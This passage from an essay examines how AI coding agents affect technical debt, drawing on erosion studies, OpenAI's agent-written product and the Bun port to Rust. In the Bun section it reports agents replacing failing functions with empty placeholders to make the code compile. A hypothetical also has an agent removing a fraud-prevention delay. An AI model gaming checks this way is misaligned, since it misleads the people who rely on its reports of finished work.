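Better instructions helped at the start, but code usually still got worse from stage to stage. When the researchers told GPT 5.5 which bad habits to avoid, its average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, below the average for the GitHub projects. But it passed every test at only 9.2% of stages, down from 14.8%.

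Those scores are now out of date. *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, November 2026) reported pass rates close to the maximum for Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash on 35 of the problems. Its pass rates are the share of tests that the final program passed, which is a more lenient measure than requiring every test in a stage to pass, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable.

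Not all of the newer models wrote tidier code. When GPT-6 Luna was given only a general reminder about quality, its programs had an average erosion of 0.70. This is good evidence for ploeh's suggestion that traditional rules about clean code may matter less for AI systems, at least in small programs that go through at most eight stages.

Chapados and colleagues then gave the agents specific feedback. Whenever an agent changed code, a tool gave it a list of the changed functions with a complexity above 6 and an instruction to simplify them. Erosion fell almost to zero for all four models and stayed there as the programs grew. The tool had no detectable effect on correctness, though the researchers couldn't rule out a small drop.

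Much of the improvement came from splitting large functions into smaller ones. When the researchers merged functions used only once back into the code that called them, only 8% to 18% of the difference in erosion remained for three of the models. The total number of branches also fell by 14% to 21%, so the code was somewhat simpler. Whether people would find it easier to understand is unknown, because the researchers didn't ask anyone.

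Agents may struggle more with code that behaves incorrectly than with code that is untidy. In Pan and colleagues' study, agents that inherited code already failing earlier tests ended with all the tests passing only 1.9% of the time, compared with 23.7% when they started the same tasks from the developers' code. This measure is harsh because the agents couldn't see the failing tests and nobody had asked them to fix the old faults. But they also completed the new task itself 7.6 percentage points less often. One agent split a program's input into lines incorrectly, then reused the faulty logic in its next task and failed that task too.

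### When repair pays the debt down

Agents that only write code faster don't solve the maintenance problem. In *You Need AI That Reduces Maintenance Costs*, James Shore supposes that each month of writing code leads to 10 days of maintenance in the first year and 5 days in every year after that. Over five years, that adds 30 days of maintenance to the roughly 20 working days spent writing the code. If AI halves the writing time and changes nothing else, the total falls from 50 days to 40. But if the firm uses the 10 days it saved to write another month's worth of code, it takes on another 30 days of maintenance.

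An agent's repair reduces technical debt when it makes the next change easier without breaking anything. Edwards-Alexander's refactoring did this, with tests after every step to catch mistakes. The empty-string fix in CCMenu removed an error but added a hidden rule that later changes must follow. Managers can look for signs of this difference without reading the code. *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* (2026) mentions two: small changes start to involve more files, and changes start to break things that used to work.

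Comprehension debt is different, because an agent can repair a program perfectly without its owners understanding it any better. They may never need to understand it better if they can state what the program should do and check independently of the agent that it does so. Suppose the online shop has recorded why it delays large refunds and has a test for the delay that agents can't change. An agent could then rewrite the refund code every week without anyone having to read it.

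Without that record and that test, a manager might ask an agent to make refunds faster, and the agent might remove the delay. Every existing test would pass, and customers would be pleased. The company would learn that the delay prevented fraud only when its fraud losses rose. The agent would have postponed the need to understand the system, and the company would have to work it out while losing money.

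Cheap agents therefore lower the repair cost in the debt rule most for firms that know what their software is supposed to do. Writing that down and building independent checks also takes time, and a firm racing a competitor may skip this work as readily as it skips reading the code.

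## Codebases written mostly by agents: OpenAI, Bun and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic have both described software that agents wrote almost entirely and that people use every day. OpenAI's account covers an internal product, and Anthropic's cover its own code and Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs. Both companies sell coding agents and chose which projects to write about, and they would have little reason to describe one that had become impossible to change. The accounts are useful mainly for explaining how a team can keep changing code it mostly hasn't read.

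### A million lines without typing

In late August 2025, three OpenAI engineers began building a product with the rule that people would write none of the code. In *Harness engineering*, Lopopolo (2026) reports that Codex wrote everything, including the tests, documentation and tools that manage the project. Five months later, the team had grown to seven, and the project had about a million lines of code and roughly 1,500 merged pull requests. Hundreds of OpenAI employees had used the product, and a few outsiders were testing it. Lopopolo estimates that the work took about a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand.

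A million lines in five months is about 45,000 a week, or 15,000 for each of the original three engineers. At 400 lines an hour, reading that share would take each engineer about 38 hours a week. The team's engineers may review a change but don't have to, and agents do almost all of the reviewing.

Instead, the engineers decided on design rules and had software enforce them. Each area of the product has the same fixed layers, from data types to the user interface, and code may depend on other layers in only one direction. Other rules limit file size and standardise names. Codex wrote tests of the overall structure and custom linters, which are programs that check code against such rules. An agent that breaks a rule gets an error message with instructions for fixing the code. The one-way dependency rule prevents circular dependencies between layers. Circular dependencies are one of the architectural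 smells that Larsen and Moghaddam counted in Java projects.

The team also had to write down what it knew, because an agent can't see a decision that engineers made in a chat thread. It first tried a single large instruction file, which quickly went out of date and left the agent less room for the task. The engineers replaced it with a map of about 100 lines that points to more detailed documents, and an agent regularly checks for documents that no longer match the code. This should reduce what Storey calls intent debt, and a team working by hand might never have done it.

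The code still got worse, because Codex copies patterns it finds in the project, including bad ones. At first the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop", but they couldn't keep up as the amount of code grew. They then wrote down "golden principles". One is to use shared functions instead of writing new ones for each purpose, which addresses the duplication that GitClear found. Another is to check the format of incoming data instead of guessing it. Background agents now look for violations and submit small refactorings, most of which a person can review in under a minute.

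The standard is that all this code be correct, maintainable and "legible to future agent runs", even where people would dislike the style. That may satisfy the newer ISO definition if agents are the intended maintainers. But rules about layers and file sizes govern a program's form and wouldn't protect something like the online shop's refund delay. Lopopolo's team relies on people to turn users' feedback into requirements, so people still need to know what the product is for.

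Few checks can delay a change because, Lopopolo writes, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". The team releases early and repairs later with every pull request, which is easier to justify when most users are colleagues than when a fault could lose a customer's money. Lopopolo writes a great deal about speed but never mentions a competitor, and the team chose to ban handwritten code to find out what agents needed. Lopopolo also admits that nobody knows how well the design of a system written by agents will stay coherent over several years.

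### Porting Bun in 11 days

Bun already had users and a long history when agents rewrote it. Jarred Sumner started it in 2021 in the programming language Zig, and people now download it more than 22 million times a month. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and Claude Code runs on it. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving the whole program, 535,496 lines excluding comments, from Zig to Rust in May 2026.

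The reason was a steady stream of memory bugs. Bun sometimes used memory after releasing it, or never released it at all. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes before the program can run. Sumner thinks the port would have taken three engineers who knew the code well about a year, during which they couldn't have fixed bugs or added features, so the team would never have done it. With a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, the port took 11 days and cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

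Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each pattern in Zig should look in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. After a trial on three files, up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once on all 1,448 files. One agent wrote each piece of code, and at least two others looked for reasons it was wrong, without seeing the first agent's reasoning. In one case, a reviewer caught code that compiled but would have released memory while another component was still using it, then released it again later.

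The agents sometimes met a target without doing the work. When Sumner told them to make the program compile, they replaced functions that had errors with empty placeholders and wrote long comments to justify other workarounds. Sumner noticed this by reading their output, then changed the instructions so that reviewers would reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. The problem stopped within hours.

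The main check was Bun's existing test suite, which is written in TypeScript and so could run on both the old and new versions. It makes nearly 1.4 million checks on Linux. Sumner merged the port after the whole suite passed on all six platforms, with no tests skipped or deleted, and after he confirmed by hand that the tests were really running.

The merge added just over a million lines, far more than one person could read in 11 days. Sumner read the guide, monitored the agents' work, checked that the reviewers were catching differences between the two versions, and compared "a lot of the code" side by side.

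### What went wrong afterwards

By 8 July, eight weeks after the merge, the team had found and fixed 19 bugs that the port introduced. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently.

One line in the Zig version added a file to a list and checked its position there. The Rust version put that step inside a kind of check that the compiler removes from released programs, so those programs never added the file to the list. Live page updates failed in some web projects, although the developers' test builds worked. Someone who didn't know this detail of Rust could compare the two lines side by side and miss the fault.

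In another case, the port left in a temporary value marked in a comment for replacement in a later phase, but nobody replaced it. As a result, the number of long filenames Bun could handle fell from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and real projects hit the limit. The smaller limit also exposed an old error that the agents had copied from the Zig code.

But the new version also fixed 128 bugs that users could reproduce in the old one. In one test that repeated the same build 2,000 times, memory use fell from 6,745 MB to 609 MB. Claude Code switched to the Rust version in June, and Sumner writes that "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026) found signs of the Rust version in his own copy of Claude Code.

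About 4% of the Rust code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where the programmer rather than the compiler has to guarantee that certain operations are safe. Sumner still plans to reduce that share and to make the code look less like translated Zig. Since the merge, the team has gone through 11 rounds of automated security review and set up constant testing of Bun's parsers with generated input.

It is harder to judge whether the new code is easier to maintain. In a comment reposted by the forum user legerdemain, Sumner wrote during the port that there was a "very high chance" of throwing it all out, and that it was an open question whether a Rust version would be maintainable. According to the July post, the new codebase feels very similar to the old one, and anyone who understands the Zig version will understand the translation. That is plausible, but nobody timed developers making the same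 change in both versions, as Borg and colleagues did with their recipe website.

### Why a port is easier than a new design

The old program determines nearly everything the new one should do, as with the copy of the Cobol compiler. If an agent doesn't know how Bun should treat an odd-length piece of text, it can read the Zig code or run it. Reviewers can compare the two versions of a function, and agents can work on thousands of small translations in parallel because the overall design already exists.

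Someone designing a new feature has no such reference. If Bun's team wanted to add a way to share files between projects, somebody would have to decide who may change a shared file and what happens if two people change it at once. An agent could choose an answer, but its own tests would only check that the code follows that choice. OpenAI's team had this problem throughout.

A port also preserves much of what the developers know. Bun's team already had what Naur calls a theory of the program, and Sumner insisted on a close translation partly so that the team could still maintain the code. The port's million lines therefore probably created much less comprehension debt than a million lines of new features would have. If the agents had also redesigned Bun, the Rust code might have been tidier but unfamiliar to everyone on the team.

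The Bun case runs against the usual worry in another way. Before AI, the team couldn't make a large repair because it had to keep shipping improvements. AI made the repair possible by reducing the work of writing code. In terms of the earlier debt rule, AI lowered D, the effort needed to bring a program up to standard, but Bun already had the tests that made it safe to accept a quick repair. A startup that skipped its tests to launch early wouldn't get the same reduction in D.

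### Anthropic's own code

Anthropic reported its largest figures in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October before a planned public share sale. According to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), which quotes an amended version, Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. From July to September, the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

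Suppose an engineer contributed 100 lines of code a day in 2024. At 45 times that rate, the engineer would contribute 4,500 lines a day, which would take more than 11 hours to read at 400 lines an hour. Engineers can't read all the code released under their names at anything near this volume.

An increase in code also doesn't mean an equal increase in work done. In June, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but the median estimate in a poll of 130 research staff was about four times as much output. If both figures are roughly right, each piece of finished work took about twice as much code as before. Some of the extra code may be useful tests, but those need maintenance too. The jump from eight to 45 in about three months is so steep that those two numbers may not measure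 the same thing.

The company's engineers say this volume is risky without strong checks. In September, Willison (2026) quoted Boris Cherny of Anthropic as saying that production code from Claude should meet a higher standard than code from a person. Cherny listed linter rules, many tests, daily runs with generated input, and automated reviews, security checks and refactoring. Without them, Cherny warned, "you can end up with a mess that is hard to maintain". These checks resemble OpenAI's system, and none of them requires a person to read the code.

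The filing is more cautious about understanding. Anthropic wrote that it doesn't expect to be able to use Claude safely to design and build new generations of frontier models without meaningful human oversight or understanding, even if that becomes technically possible. This commitment covers only AI models, so engineers could keep it while understanding little of the ordinary software around them. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports that Claude already "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work.

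The evidence on reliability is mixed and mostly anecdotal. PulseAugur's *Anthropic's Claude now writes 80% of company's code* describes a case from Anthropic's June paper in which Claude made more than 800 fixes and cut one kind of error a thousandfold within weeks, work that Anthropic estimated would have taken a person four years. But Bun's 19 faults are a detailed record of failures in agent-written code inside the company, and Orosz found the bug on Claude's website that deleted the first words people typed. The Bun team explained how its faults arose, but an agent, a person or haste could have caused the website bug. Neither case gives a failure rate to compare with the years before agents.

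Anthropic links AI-driven development to competition more directly than OpenAI does in its post. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the company's core plan as "closing the loop", which means having AI systems build their own successors, and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. But the plan concerns research on new models, and it doesn't show that competition has led engineers to read less code. A company that believes it must do this to compete would have a strong reason to remove any step that waits for a person, including review, though Cherny's list suggests that it would also have to pay for a lot of automated checking.

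### Limiting output to what people can review

Some developers who work closely with agents think it is a mistake to produce so much code. In *Thoughts on slowing the fuck down*, Zechner (2026) reports hearing from more and more people, at companies small and large, that they have "agentically coded themselves into a corner". They had let agents make the design decisions and had stopped reviewing the code. Willison thinks these criticisms have considerable credibility because Mario Zechner created Pi, a framework for building agents.

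Zechner argues that people's slowness limits how quickly they can damage a codebase. A careless programmer can add only so many small errors in a day, and eventually the code becomes so painful to work with that someone cleans it up. A large group of agents has no such limit, and people who don't read the code don't notice the problem until they can't add a new feature. By then agents may not be able to help either. An agent has to search for the code it needs, and as the program grows, the agent finds a smaller share of the relevant code. It then rewrites code that already exists, and the duplicates make the next search harder.

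OpenAI's automated rules are a partial answer because they turn one engineer's complaint into a check on every later change. Zechner accepts that written instructions can prevent particular kinds of error, but points out that someone must first see the agent make them. A team that leaves review to agents will mostly learn about errors that users report or existing checks catch. Controlled tests of agents on clean and messy code support only part of the argument, since agents often coped with untidy code but did worse when it contained hidden faults.

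Bun is a weaker counterexample than its size suggests, because the port met most of Zechner's conditions for using agents. Zechner recommends them for tasks that don't require understanding the whole system and where the agent can check its own results, provided a person makes the final judgement on quality. For everything else, Zechner proposes that developers generate only as much code each day as they can review, and write the overall design by hand.

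Ronacher (2026) reaches a similar view in *The Final Bottleneck* by treating code review as a queue. If changes arrive faster than people can review them, the backlog grows without end. OpenClaw, an open-source project for running AI agents, had more than 2,500 pull requests waiting in February. Many such changes go out of date before anyone reads them. Pi, by contrast, automatically closes pull requests from people its maintainers don't already trust and sometimes stops taking contributions altogether.

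Ronacher says that more and more people admit they no longer know what is in their own codebase. The deeper objection is that a machine can't be accountable for a failure, so as long as a person is accountable, that person needs to understand what the machine produced. Ronacher doesn't claim to know whether individuals will remain accountable, and considers a future in which a company answers for its software as a factory does for its cloth, with nobody responsible for any particular piece.

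These warnings come from private conversations, and Zechner calls the evidence anecdotal. People who are stuck are more likely to seek out a well-known critic, and companies are more likely to publish their successes. Neither side can point to years of maintenance. OpenAI's product was five months old when Lopopolo wrote about it, and the Rust version of Bun had been in the main codebase for eight weeks. At Anthropic, Claude's share of merged code was still in the low single digits in February 2025. A program can take longer than that to become hard to change, as did the compiler in Naur's example, which took about ten years.

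If a team merges only code that people have read, how much it slows down depends on how fast they can read. The table estimates how much code OpenAI's original three engineers could have merged under this rule if each had spent 20 hours a week on review. It compares that amount with the 45,000 lines a week that the project actually gained, and assumes that Lopopolo's estimate of a tenfold speedup is correct.

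| Lines read per hour | Weekly limit for the team | Share of actual output | Speed compared with hand coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 24,000 | 53% | 5.3 times |
| 200 | 12,000 | 27% | 2.7 times |
| 100 | 6,000 | 13% | 1.3 times |

A team that reads quickly would still work about five times as fast as it could by hand. If it reads only 100 lines an hour, which may be realistic for difficult code, the advantage almost disappears. The senior sign-off that Treadwell described at Amazon would slow the team further, because only some engineers could do the reading. These figures underestimate the advantage if reviewers ask for shorter code, since half the lines might do the same job.

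Even in the first row, a firm would be much slower than a rival that keeps the full tenfold speedup. Orosz (2026), in *Ideas*, argues that slowing down would be the rational response to a doubling of code output in six months, but asks "who's acting rationally?" A limit would slow a firm least where reviewers can safely skim, as with a one-off script or a close translation, and most in new and intricate code, where not reading is riskiest.
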